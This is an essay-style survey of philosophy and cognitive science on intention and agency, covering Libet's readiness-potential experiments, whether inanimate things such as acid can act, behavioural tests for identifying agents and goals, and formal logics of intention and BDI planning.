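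The students also reported when they felt a faint pulse to the hand, and their reports were about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for this error would put the urge about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins to initiate even a spontaneous act before the person is aware of deciding to do it. They thought that people could still consciously veto the movement at the last moment, since the students reported suppressing some urges. They also said their evidence did not rule out that people consciously initiate actions they deliberate about first.

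Even on these figures, the students were aware of wanting to move before the muscle became active. The timings could therefore show at most that the conscious intention did not begin the process. It could still have helped to cause the movement, as a domino in the middle of a row helps to knock over the last one. An intention may also have been present before the students were aware of it. As Searle allowed, an intention need not be conscious, and an unconscious one could still cause the movement.

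### Whether people can time their intentions

In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, a 2023 review, Triggiani, Kreiman, Mele and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly 40 studies that repeated Libet's experiment. On average, people reported that the intention came 122 milliseconds before the movement. In the six studies that compared the intention with brain activity, the activity began an average of 479 milliseconds before the reported time of the intention.

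But Triggiani and colleagues doubt that people can report accurately when an intention began. In one experiment they describe, participants pressed a button that gave no sensation of a click, then heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later that seemed to mark the press. The later the beep, the later people said they had intended to press. The beep could not have delayed an intention that came before it, so people must have worked out the time partly from what happened afterwards. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the brain 200 milliseconds after the movement started made the reported time of the intention 16 milliseconds earlier.

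Other researchers have probed people's intentions before they move instead of asking about them afterwards. In a 2008 experiment, participants moved whenever they chose, but had to cancel the movement if they heard a tone after thinking of moving. From the tones that stopped a movement, the experimenters calculated that people had access to their intention about 1.4 seconds before acting. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, found a similar difference between the two methods within the same participants. In their own reports, participants placed the intention about 150 milliseconds before the act, but when the researchers questioned them repeatedly, it appeared up to two seconds before.

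This weakens the claim that awareness lags far behind preparation but does not refute it, since in the 2008 experiment the readiness potential still began before awareness, about 2.2 seconds before the movement. Perhaps a proximal intention forms gradually and has no exact starting time. If so, we can't tell from the reports when the intention began, though we may be able to tell when it became definite enough to notice.

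### Random activity reaching a threshold

Libet's conclusion also depends on what the readiness potential is. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of it reflects random activity and not preparation for a particular movement. In their model, activity in the brain's motor system drifts up and down, and a movement starts when it happens to reach a threshold. We can write the model as

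*du* = (*I* − *ku*) *dt* + *cξ*√*dt*

where *u* is the level of activity, *I* is a weak, constant push from the task of moving at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is random noise and *c* is the strength of the noise. Without noise, the activity would settle at *I*/*k*, below the threshold, and the person would never move. With noise, it fluctuates around that level until it happens to cross the threshold.

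The activity changes gradually, so if it is high at one moment, it was probably fairly high just before. Researchers also average only the stretches of recording that end in a movement. The average therefore rises towards the threshold even if nobody was preparing to move. If we averaged the water level in the seconds before each wave that broke over a sea wall, that average would also rise, although most rises never reach the top of the wall.

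Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the movement. They then interrupted participants with clicks at unpredictable times and told them to press a button at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a voltage change that had begun well before the click. The model explains this, because people should respond faster if their brain activity is already near the threshold.

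On this model, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement starts, at roughly the time people report the urge. The long gap that Libet found would then not separate a decision from awareness of it. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that they showed that the readiness potential could reflect random activity, not that it does.

Some later results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared actions that people timed themselves with actions they performed on instruction. Brain signals became more alike across trials in the period before self-timed actions, which suggests some consistent preparation. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that brain activity predicted a mouse's lever pulls three to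 five seconds ahead. But preparation can begin before a decision is final, so neither result shows that the start of the readiness potential marks a decision to move.

*Tuning into the brain* (2025) argues that the readiness potential may be part of the information people use to report an intention, and may sometimes prompt the report, without causing the intention or the action.

### Choices that matter

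Nothing depended on when Libet's students flicked their fingers. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices like these with choices that had consequences. They showed people the names of two charities and asked them to press a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks of trials, the key determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key the person pressed.

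The 18 people whose data Maoz and colleagues analysed took the consequential choices seriously. They spent about 2.3 seconds on each, compared with 1.0 second on each arbitrary choice. Their consequential choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the arbitrary choices, about what chance would produce. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or much weaker before the consequential ones. The difference remained in a comparison of the faster consequential choices with the slower arbitrary ones, so the extra time for thought probably does not explain it.

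This fits the view that random activity settles a choice when there is no reason to prefer either option, while people's values settle it when something is at stake. It also means we cannot assume Libet's findings apply to choices people make for reasons. But Maoz and colleagues did not ask when participants became aware of their decisions. The missing readiness potential therefore does not show that a conscious proximal intention caused the key press, since other brain activity may have come first.

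### The agreement to move

Mele has pointed out that Libet's students had already agreed to move. Before the spot began to circle, each consciously intended to flick a finger or wrist at some point during the trial. This was a distal intention, and the readiness potential came after it. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the students became aware late of the exact timing of the movement, not of the decision to make it.

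Libet's experiment is therefore about when someone carries out a prior intention. A runner who has decided to set off whenever she feels ready may not consciously choose the exact second, but her decision to run may still make a difference. In Schurger and colleagues' model, the earlier intention to move at some point likewise brings activity closer to the threshold, and random fluctuations determine the moment. Their everyday example is someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach to drink while reading, and later takes a sip at no particular moment.

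Recordings from individual brain cells also support Mele's point. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2022 study of paralysed patients who saw on a screen which movement to attempt, then attempted it when they chose. Activity in part of the parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movements, began when the instruction appeared, before the patients decided it was time to move.

Brain activity can also precede awareness of a distal intention, at least when the intended action is only seconds away. In a 2014 experiment described in the same review, 22 participants formed an intention to press a key, waited about two and a half seconds, and then pressed it. A distinctive brain signal began about 380 milliseconds before the reported start of the intention. These participants too had agreed beforehand to press the key, so the experiment did not time their first intention to press it. Unless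 intentions arise from nothing, we should expect some brain activity to precede them.

### Acts with no plan

Libet's students had agreed beforehand to move, and they had to do so without any outside prompt. Only the timing of their movements was spontaneous, so calling the movements themselves "spontaneous" makes them sound too much like waving back at someone. A man who waves back hasn't agreed to wave, and he does it because he sees somebody waving.

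Three of Libet's students were occasionally surprised to find that they had moved without first being aware of wanting to. If these movements were intentional, an intentional movement doesn't require a conscious urge just before it. But the students were doing what they had agreed to do, so these movements may have carried out a prior intention.

An experiment from 1990, which Triggiani and colleagues also describe, came closer to testing unplanned movements. Eight people counted down from 3,521 in threes while the experimenters watched for small hand movements and asked whether the person had noticed making them. A readiness potential preceded even the unnoticed movements, though it was smaller on average than before conscious movements. By Anscombe's test, the unnoticed movements were not intentional, because people were unaware of making them. A readiness potential therefore can't by itself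 show that someone has an intention, and it would not show whether the man who waves has an intention in action.

An intention in action is also hard to study using a flick of the finger, because the flick is over almost at once and the experiments measure what comes before it. They don't show whether an intention keeps a longer action on course, as it might when someone has to keep waving until a friend notices.

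## Actions by inanimate things

"The acid dissolved the zinc" has the same grammar as "The cook dissolved the sugar", but acid has no mind and therefore no intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether the acid did something or the first sentence only looks like a report of an action.

Neither the acid that dissolves the zinc nor the man who waves back has a prior intention. If a prior intention distinguished acting on purpose from merely causing something, the man's wave would be in the same category as the acid's dissolving of the zinc.

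### The case for saying that the acid acted

In *Agents and their actions*, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman defend the ordinary way of talking. People say that oxygen rusts iron, and they call some substances cleaning agents. Alvarez and Hyman think we should take this literally, because to act is to cause an event. Their argument comes to this:

1. Whatever exercises a power to make something happen is an agent.
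2. Acid has the power to make zinc dissolve, and exercises it when zinc falls in.
3. So the acid is an agent, and dissolving the zinc is something it does.

Unlike acid, a person can choose whether to use a power, and can choose for a reason. Alvarez and Hyman hold that this ability distinguishes one kind of agent, but that something can be an agent without it.

Hyman supports the first premise with a point about verbs. "Grind" plainly means the same when a cook grinds meat as when a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, and it couldn't if acting always involved intention. We assume that a man building a shed knows what he is doing, and we don't assume this about wasps building a nest, but the assumption comes from what we know about men and wasps rather than from the meaning of "build". Similarly, if we hear that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square, we assume that he was wearing clothes, although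 clothes are not part of the meaning of "walk". A few verbs, such as "murder", do include thought or intention in their meaning, which is why a shark can kill a swimmer but can't murder one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people apply the same notion of cause to animate and inanimate things. Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips showed people animations of collisions in which an object was either animate or inanimate but moved in the same way. Whether the object was animate made no difference to their judgments of it as a cause. However, the participants were judging causes, so the result doesn't show that they thought of the inanimate object as acting.

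### Taylor and Chisholm against inanimate agents

The American philosopher Richard Taylor denied in 1966 that inanimate matter could be an agent. One of his arguments, as Alvarez and Hyman present it, is about passivity:

1. An agent acts to bring about changes, whereas a patient is something acted upon.
2. Inanimate things only react to what happens to them, so they are always acted upon.
3. So inanimate things are never agents, and only beings that move themselves, such as animals, people and God, are agents.

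Alvarez and Hyman reply that nothing is simply an agent or simply a patient. A boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one. Similarly, when acid dissolves zinc, the zinc uses up the acid and releases hydrogen from it, so each is both agent and patient.

They also reject the second premise. It is plausible for sticks and stones, but much less so for acid, radium or a volcano. What something does always depends partly on its nature and partly on its circumstances. The acid could not dissolve the zinc until the zinc fell in, but water in the same beaker would not have dissolved it at all. People also react to circumstances. The man who waves back is responding to someone else's wave, but nobody would call him passive for that reason.

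Taylor's other argument is about choice:

1. Something is an agent only if it is up to that thing whether it acts.
2. It never makes sense to say that it is up to the acid whether it dissolves the zinc.
3. So the acid is not an agent.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had similarly claimed that a power to produce an effect implies a power not to produce it. Alvarez and Hyman accept Taylor's second premise, that it is not up to the acid whether it uses its power, but say that the acid can still have the power. Taylor's argument therefore depends on his first premise, that a thing has such a power only if it can choose whether to use it, which is the point in dispute. Human beings also seem to provide counterexamples to this premise. Hyman describes someone who pulls a blanket over himself in his sleep, and counts this as an action even though the sleeper did not choose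 to do it.

Roderick Chisholm, who invented the story of the nephew and his uncle, had a different reason for excluding the acid. He held that a person can cause something to happen, but that among inanimate objects causation is a relation between events or states of affairs. Applied to the acid, the argument is:

1. Where only inanimate things are involved, the causes are events or states of affairs.
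2. The acid is a substance, not an event or a state of affairs.
3. So the acid did not, strictly speaking, cause the zinc to dissolve. The cause was an event, such as the zinc's coming into contact with the acid.

Alvarez and Hyman reject the first premise, since they think substances have causal powers of their own. The two descriptions also seem compatible, because the zinc's falling in explains why it dissolved when it did, while the acid's power explains why it dissolved at all. Chisholm might answer that people are special because they can cause things without anything causing them to do so. Alvarez and Hyman reply that, even if true, this shows only that we must explain voluntary human actions differently from the actions of acid.

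Hyman traces the reluctance to recognise inanimate agents to the seventeenth-century belief that matter is inert. John Locke argued that when one ball strikes another, it only passes on motion that it has received. He thought we get the idea of producing motion from moving our own bodies by willing it. His evidence was that the first ball loses as much motion as the second gains. But if producing motion means increasing the total amount of motion, people do not produce any either, because the conservation of energy applies to human bodies too. Hyman concludes that if Locke's argument worked, there would be no actions at all, apart from miracles.

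According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "agency" has a very broad sense, in which it is found almost everywhere, and a narrower, more usual sense that covers only intentional actions. Hyman denies that the dispute is merely about words, because philosophers who restrict agency to people do not say they are using the word in a technical sense. His point about verbs is convincing. Still, both sides can agree that the acid made the zinc dissolve and that the acid had no choice, so not much depends on which side is right about the word "agent".

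### The accordion effect

Davidson's criterion, that an action must be intentional under some description, excludes what the acid does. He also noticed that we describe the effects of people's actions differently from the effects of other events. If a man comes home and flips the switch on purpose, we say that he also turned on the light and alerted the prowler. This is called the accordion effect: each consequence of an action gives us another description of what the person did.

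The man need not have intended the consequences. In one of Davidson's examples, somebody tells a companion "your bat is on hackwards". We can say that the speaker offended the companion, even if he meant neither to say those words nor to offend anyone. But the person must have intended something, so the effect does not apply to the naval officer if a wave throws him against the firing button.

Davidson wrote in "Agency" that the accordion effect "is limited to agents". Suppose Jones swings a bat, the bat hits a ball, and the ball breaks a window. On Davidson's account, Jones both hit the ball and broke the window, but we do not say that the bat or its movement broke the window, although the bat's movement caused the breakage. He accepted that the ball broke the window, but took this to be a short way of saying that the ball's motion caused the window to break.

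The acid seems to behave like the bat. Suppose a woman drops zinc into the acid, the hydrogen reaches a flame and explodes, and the explosion breaks a window. We would say she broke the window, but we would hardly say the acid did. Other inanimate things are less like the bat. If a storm blows down a tree and the tree crushes a greenhouse, most people would say the storm destroyed the greenhouse.

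The accordion effect has limits for people too. In Davidson's example, Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Jones did not shoot Clifford, and we may hesitate to say that he killed him. Yet, as Hyman points out, we readily say that Stalin killed millions and that Louis XIV built Versailles. The effect is therefore only a rough guide to whether something is an agent. Davidson called it a mark of agency but thought it unsatisfactory as a criterion, because it works only in some cases and does not explain why moving a finger was an action in the first place.

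Taylor's explanation was that people cause their own actions. Davidson rejected this, as did Alvarez and Hyman, for similar reasons. Suppose a woman causes her action of moving her finger. If this causing is itself an action, she must cause it too, and so on without end. If it is not an action, Taylor has explained acting by something even more obscure, a causing that is not a doing. Davidson added that if the causing is just the action itself, then saying she caused her action only means that she performed it.

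Alvarez and Hyman keep the idea that people are causes but change the account of what they cause. On their view, the woman causes her finger to move, and her action is her causing of that movement. Likewise, the acid's action is its causing the zinc to dissolve. Davidson would object that this explains nothing. When we say that a brick broke a window, we can mention the brick's motion and look for a law connecting such motions with breakages. He thought we could give no similar explanation when we say that a person caused something, if we mean this in a sense that does not reduce to one event causing another.

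### Dropping the zinc in

Whether or not the acid acted, we can compare it with people who put the zinc in. A teacher decides on Monday to make hydrogen in Tuesday's class, and on Tuesday she drops a lump of zinc into a beaker of acid. A student walking past another beaker of acid sees a lump of zinc beside it and drops the zinc in on the spur of the moment. Someone pushes a third person against a bench, and a lump of zinc falls into a beaker of acid. The acid dissolves the zinc in the same way each time.

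The teacher had a prior intention and carried it out. The student had none, but if we ask her why she dropped the zinc in, she can say that she wanted to see it fizz, or that she had no particular reason. So Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to her, and she had an intention in action. The person who was pushed had no intention of putting zinc in acid, before or during the fall. If we ask why the acid dissolved the zinc, we can only be asking for a cause.

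The student could therefore have acted on purpose even though she, like the acid, had no prior intention. She still had an intention in action, whereas the acid had no intention of any kind.

The acid example shows that something can cause a change without having an intention, and Hyman's sleeper shows that this is true even of a human being. Neither example explains what the student has that the acid and the sleeper lack. Anscombe would say that the student knows what she is doing and can answer the question "Why?", while a causal theorist would say that her intention guided her hand. Some researchers have looked for a test that does not depend on asking anyone, often because they want to know when a machine is pursuing a goal.

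### Telling an agent that its action will fail

A natural idea is that someone who does A in order to bring about G would not do A if they learned that it would not bring about G. The researcher Gietelink Oldenziel turns this into a procedure in *the intentional agency experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes the world by a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and supposes that a robot can choose from a list of actions. To test whether the robot has goal G:

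1. Find the action *a* that makes G most likely. In symbols, this is the action with the highest value of *P*(*G* | do(*a*)), where "do" means that we are considering what would happen if the robot did *a*.
2. If the robot chooses a different action, conclude that it does not have goal G.
3. If it chooses the best action, tell it that this action has no chance of bringing about G, and let it choose again.
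4. If it now chooses the next best action, tell it that this one will fail too, and continue until it makes a choice that does not fit the goal.

The more rounds the robot passes, the more agency it has with respect to G. Agency is therefore a matter of degree.

The acid fails at the start because it has no list of actions to choose from and no way to receive the information that touching the zinc will not dissolve it. A commenter called Vaniver asked how the procedure establishes this. A rock in a bowl always rolls towards the bottom, as if that were its goal, and the procedure records only what the rock does, not what else it could have done. Vaniver suggested that we rely on physics to tell the difference. We see nothing about the rock that would let it float, so we infer that floating was not an option.

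Gietelink Oldenziel replied that talk of possible actions makes sense only within a simplified model of the world, and that even a human has no alternatives in a fully deterministic model. This is reasonable, but it means that someone has to decide which things have options before applying the test. The test is therefore more useful for identifying an agent's goals than for identifying which things are agents.

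A thermostat gets further than the acid, passing the first round but failing the second. When the room is cold, it switches on the heater, which is the best thing it can do to warm the room. If we disconnect the heater, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, because it registers only the temperature. Vaniver points out that it reacts to more than a rock does but does not consider what would happen if it did something else.

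We can't tell an ant that its route to the sugar will fail, so Gietelink Oldenziel suggests blocking the route and seeing whether the ant finds a way round. An ant that does so passes a round or two of the test. But blocking the route is only a rough substitute for telling the ant that it will fail. If the ant climbs over the obstacle, we should conclude that the old route could still succeed, not that the ant chose a new action.

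The student who dropped the zinc in to see it fizz would pass the test. If she had learned that the beaker contained only water, she would have left the zinc where it was, or perhaps looked for some acid. This would be true even if she had formed no prior intention. Telling her about the water might make her stop and think, and so form a prior intention she would not otherwise have had, but the test depends only on how she would respond to the information.

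The test is less useful for actions without a further aim. If a man is kicking a door in anger and someone tells him that this will not open it, he may well carry on. That shows he was not kicking it *in order to* open it, but he was still kicking it on purpose. In Anscombe's terms, the test identifies the intention with which someone acts, so it can miss intentional actions that have no such intention.

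*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) uses a similar test to identify which of an action's known effects a person intends. Suppose smoking gives someone pleasure and damages their lungs. They would stop smoking if it no longer gave them pleasure, but not if it no longer damaged their lungs, so they smoke for the pleasure and not for the damage. The acid dissolves the zinc, gives off hydrogen and warms the beaker, but nothing makes one of these effects its aim and the others side effects. Compagno similarly remarks that a boulder rolling down a slope may miss a tree but cannot *fail* to hit it.

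### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg judge a system only by its behaviour. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics or take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. Planets are easier to predict by physics, and animals by the intentional stance.

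Orseau and colleagues make this precise by comparing two kinds of description. A description of a system as a *device* gives a rule that connects its inputs with its outputs. A description of it as an *agent* gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it. They begin by treating the two as equally likely, and then use Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>)

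Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible agents, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is its probability averaged over possible devices. In the general version of the method, simpler rules and goals can start with more weight.

One experiment compared two descriptions of a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as a device, following a rule that depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved, or as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was over 900 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device description was much more probable.

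The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because hardly any simple rule would have got it there. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description fitted better, as long as the method allowed for occasional changes of goal. When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither description fitted well, and the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device.

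The acid is almost certainly a device. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone, which we could describe as wanting to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain its curved path separately, whereas Newton's laws already account for it. Chemistry likewise explains what the acid does. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heater if the room is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. Whether an ant is a device could depend on how it reaches the sugar. If it took different routes around different obstacles, a goal would probably describe it best. If it only turned towards the stronger scent at each step, a rule might do just as well, as with the triangle that followed walls.

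The result depends on the observer's knowledge as well as on the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective. But this dependence makes the method a poor guide to whether someone acted on purpose. Whether the student meant to drop the zinc in does not depend on what an observer finds easiest to describe. Her action also lasted only a moment, which gives the method very little behaviour to analyse.

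Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). Even if treating a system as having a goal has predicted its behaviour so far, we need a reason to expect this to work in new situations. jbkjr replied that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed that explaining why they would hold takes further assumptions about how the system works.

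### Adapting to different consequences

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. They propose testing for this by changing the situation and seeing what the system does. They contrast a firm, which would change its prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

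Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can go either way, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts choosing left, its policy depends on the consequences of its choice.

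Kenton and colleagues add two checks. In the first, they make the mouse end up in the same place whatever it chooses. If its policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about, and the choice is a genuine decision. In the second, they stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

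Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose what is best for their goals. Another is that only decisions respond to their consequences in the way the procedure tests for. The proof can't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent, because that claim is nearly the same as the second of these assumptions.

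The acid fails the test because it would react with zinc by the same rule whether the hydrogen escaped or stayed in the beaker, and whether the dissolved zinc was useful or harmful to somebody. Cooling the beaker slows the reaction, but the rule that connects temperature with speed stays the same.

The thermostat fails for the same reason. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent on its own, but that it is one together with the process that created it. They take the same view of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the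 finished policy usually does not adapt. A system that could learn about changed consequences while running, and adapt its policy to them, would count as an agent without retraining.

An ant that learned to abandon a path when it stopped leading to sugar would pass the test by itself. An ant with fixed rules would not, although, as with the thermostat, we could treat the ant and the evolution of its species as one system that passes.

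Including the process of creation makes it hard to know where to stop. A manufacturer who uses acid to clean metal would switch to another liquid if the acid stopped working, so the acid and the manufacturer together also pass the test. Yet the manufacturer clearly seems to be the agent and the acid a tool. The thermostat's designers seem to be agents for the same reason, and it is not obvious that the thermostat is an agent at all.

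Kenton and colleagues also criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues. If a system makes only one choice between two options, any rule for it is already so short that describing its goal cannot be simpler. Judging only by actual behaviour may also lead us to mistake lucky results for purpose, as with the rock in the pipe. The point about single choices is good and also applies to the student. The rock is a less convincing example, because "it stays where it is" describes it very simply as a device.

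| | Would it change course on learning that its action will fail? | Does a goal describe its behaviour better than a rule? | Would it adapt its policy if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | About equally well | Not on its own |
| Ant | Perhaps, to a limited extent | It depends on what the ant does | Only if it can learn about the change |
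| Student who drops the zinc in on impulse, to see it fizz | Yes | One act is too little to tell | Yes, if she knew about the change |

None of these tests requires a prior intention or practical knowledge, so a mouse can pass Kenton and colleagues' test even though it cannot say why it went left. That may be an advantage if we want to count animals as agents, but it means that passing the test does not settle whether something acts intentionally in Anscombe's sense.

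*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* to AI systems and calls this *functional agency*. The agency is "functional" because the definition concerns how a system works, not whether it has conscious experience, so a computer program could have it without experiencing anything. The paper acknowledges that the conditions for agency in AI research are generally much looser than those for human agency.

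## Intention in the logics of agency

Some tests for agency can classify a mouse or a thermostat without mentioning intentions. Logicians who study agency instead set up a formal language for saying that someone intends, tries or does something, and then work out what follows. To do this, they have to decide what an action is. It might be a labelled step from one moment to the next, an event that fits someone's plan, or a choice among possible futures. This decision largely determines whether a logic can distinguish between a phone call planned the day before, a spontaneous wave, and acid dissolving zinc.

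### Intention as a persistent goal

The definition that many later logics build on or react against comes from two computer scientists, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They built intention out of belief, goals and time instead of treating it as a basic notion. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, and its parts come to this, where *x* is an agent, *p* a statement and *a* an action:

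- BEL(*x*, *p*): *x* believes that *p*.
- CHOOSE(*x*, *p*): *p* is true in every future that *x* has settled on, out of those *x* believes possible.
- LATER *p*: *p* is not true now but will be.
- NEVER *p*: *p* is not true now and never will be.
- *p* BEFORE *q*: if *q* ever comes true, *p* comes true first.
- HAPPENS *a*: *a* is about to take place.
- DONE(*x*, *a*): *x* has just done *a*.
- *p*?; *a*: *p* is true, and *a* follows immediately.

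With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", a *persistent goal* is

PGOAL(*x*, *p*) = CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ [(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, NEVER *p*)) BEFORE ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)].

In words, *x* is aiming for *p*, believes that *p* is not yet true, and will not give up until *x* believes that *p* has come true or never will. Intending to do an action is then a persistent goal of a particular kind:

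INTEND(*x*, *a*) = PGOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, BEL(*x*, HAPPENS *a*)?; *a*)).

The agent's goal is to have done *a* immediately after believing that *a* was about to happen. The belief condition excludes accidents. Suppose a woman who intends to phone her friend sits on her phone, and it dials the friend's number. If her goal were only to have phoned, she would have achieved it. But she did not believe that she was about to phone, so she has not carried out her intention. Under the same definition, Chisholm's nephew did not carry out his intention to kill his uncle, because just before the collision he did not believe that he was about to kill him.

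The logic does less well with Davidson's climber. He may feel his grip going and believe, correctly, that he is about to let go. Whether he then carries out his intention depends on whether he is the agent of the loosening. The logic does not explain what makes someone the agent of an event, because each model just lists who the agent is. This also handles the case of the acid, since a model can list its dissolving of the zinc as an event with no agent.

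The logic can easily describe the woman who planned her call, since she had the intention on Monday and acted on Tuesday. It can also describe a man who begins to intend to wave at the moment he starts waving, but his goal would have to be persistent, meaning that he keeps it until he believes he has succeeded or never will. Someone who waves on a whim might lose interest halfway, before believing either. By this definition he did not intend to wave, and the logic would describe his wave in the same terms as a sneeze he felt coming.

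### Repairing the definition

Creel and colleagues discuss three objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. One is that the theory lets people get what they intend without doing anything. Suppose a woman has the persistent goal of winning the lottery:

1. The theory assumes that nobody pursues a goal for ever, so at some point she drops it.
2. She drops it only if she believes that she has won or that she never will.
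3. She never comes to believe that winning is impossible.
4. So she comes to believe that she has won.
5. She is never wrong about whether she has won, so she has won.

This argument does not require her to buy a ticket. Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that nobody puts off acting for ever. But if the old assumptions stay in place, the conclusion still follows, because adding an assumption cannot remove a theorem. The woman now eventually acts, but it is still not her action that guarantees the win.

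Singh also pointed out that, on this account, nobody could intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires believing that one has not yet achieved it, and someone who has just rung a bell believes they have rung it. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend an action together with an outcome. A lumberjack wants a deeper cut from each stroke, and someone who rings an alarm again a second later wants to warn whoever is within earshot by then. This answer works for the lumberjack, but less well for someone who drums on a table for no particular reason, because each tap may have the same purpose as the last, or none.

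The remaining objection is that, on the original definition, people who pursue several plans at once would need to know in advance how to fit all the steps together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intention. In a *weak* intention, the agent has a persistent goal of having done an action with a certain outcome. A *strong* intention adds the belief that the action is happening now and will have that outcome. They suggest that the two correspond roughly to Searle's prior intention and intention in action.

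The distinction between weak and strong intention matches Searle's less closely than it appears to. Searle's prior intention causes the intention in action, whereas a strong intention contains a weak one. The man who waves back can therefore acquire both at once, so a weak intention need not be formed beforehand. A strong intention also rules out any doubt about success. Davidson's writer, who doesn't know whether all ten carbon copies are coming out, therefore cannot have a strong intention to make ten copies, although he seems to be making them intentionally.

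In their course slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) raise a further difficulty about intending a result. Suppose a man wants sunshine and plans to eat breakfast just before sunrise. Sunshine will immediately follow something he does, so he counts as intending it, although his breakfast does not make the sun rise. To avoid this, they require him to believe that nobody and nothing else, including nature, will bring the result about. This deals with the sunrise, but it constrains only what the man believes, not how his intention has to lead to what he does.

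### Plans waiting to be carried out

Designers of *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) systems usually follow Bratman in treating intentions as plans. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe intentions in Bratman's sense as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. They credit him with showing that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill.

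In Herzig and Lorini's example of how such a plan leads to action, a researcher intends to go to Bordeaux and Frankfurt. She puts the trips in order, then breaks down the trip to Bordeaux into buying a ticket and taking the metro, a train and a tram. When it is time to take the tram, she breaks that step down into finding the stop, buying another ticket and getting on. An agent plans further when an intention is for the future and tries to act immediately when it is for the present.

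A system also has to keep track of *when* it will do things. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of a hypothetical household robot called Bobby. The first drops each task as soon as someone gives it another, so it finishes nothing. The second puts off every task until the last moment and reaches the shop after closing time. The third keeps a timetable but cannot rearrange it. Its owner tells it to shop at two and cook at six, but somebody else has it clean the house from noon until three. It cannot move the shopping to a later time, so dinner does not get made.

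In their own system, an intention is a pair (*a*, *t*), an action and the time for doing it. The system stores these pairs in one database and beliefs in another. The formula do(*a*)<sub>*t*</sub> means that the agent does *a* between time *t* and the next moment. The agent need not believe that the conditions for an intended action will hold, but it must not believe that they won't. So Bobby can plan a dinner assuming that the guests will come, but must drop the plan if it learns that they won't. It must also be possible to carry out all the intentions together. If Bobby has only enough money for food or cleaning equipment, it can intend to buy either one but not both.

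In this logic, an action is a labelled step in time, and the label is the same whether or not the agent intended the action. If Bobby buys food, do(food)<sub>0</sub> is true even if the database contained no intention to buy it. To find out whether an action carried out an intention, we have to check the database.

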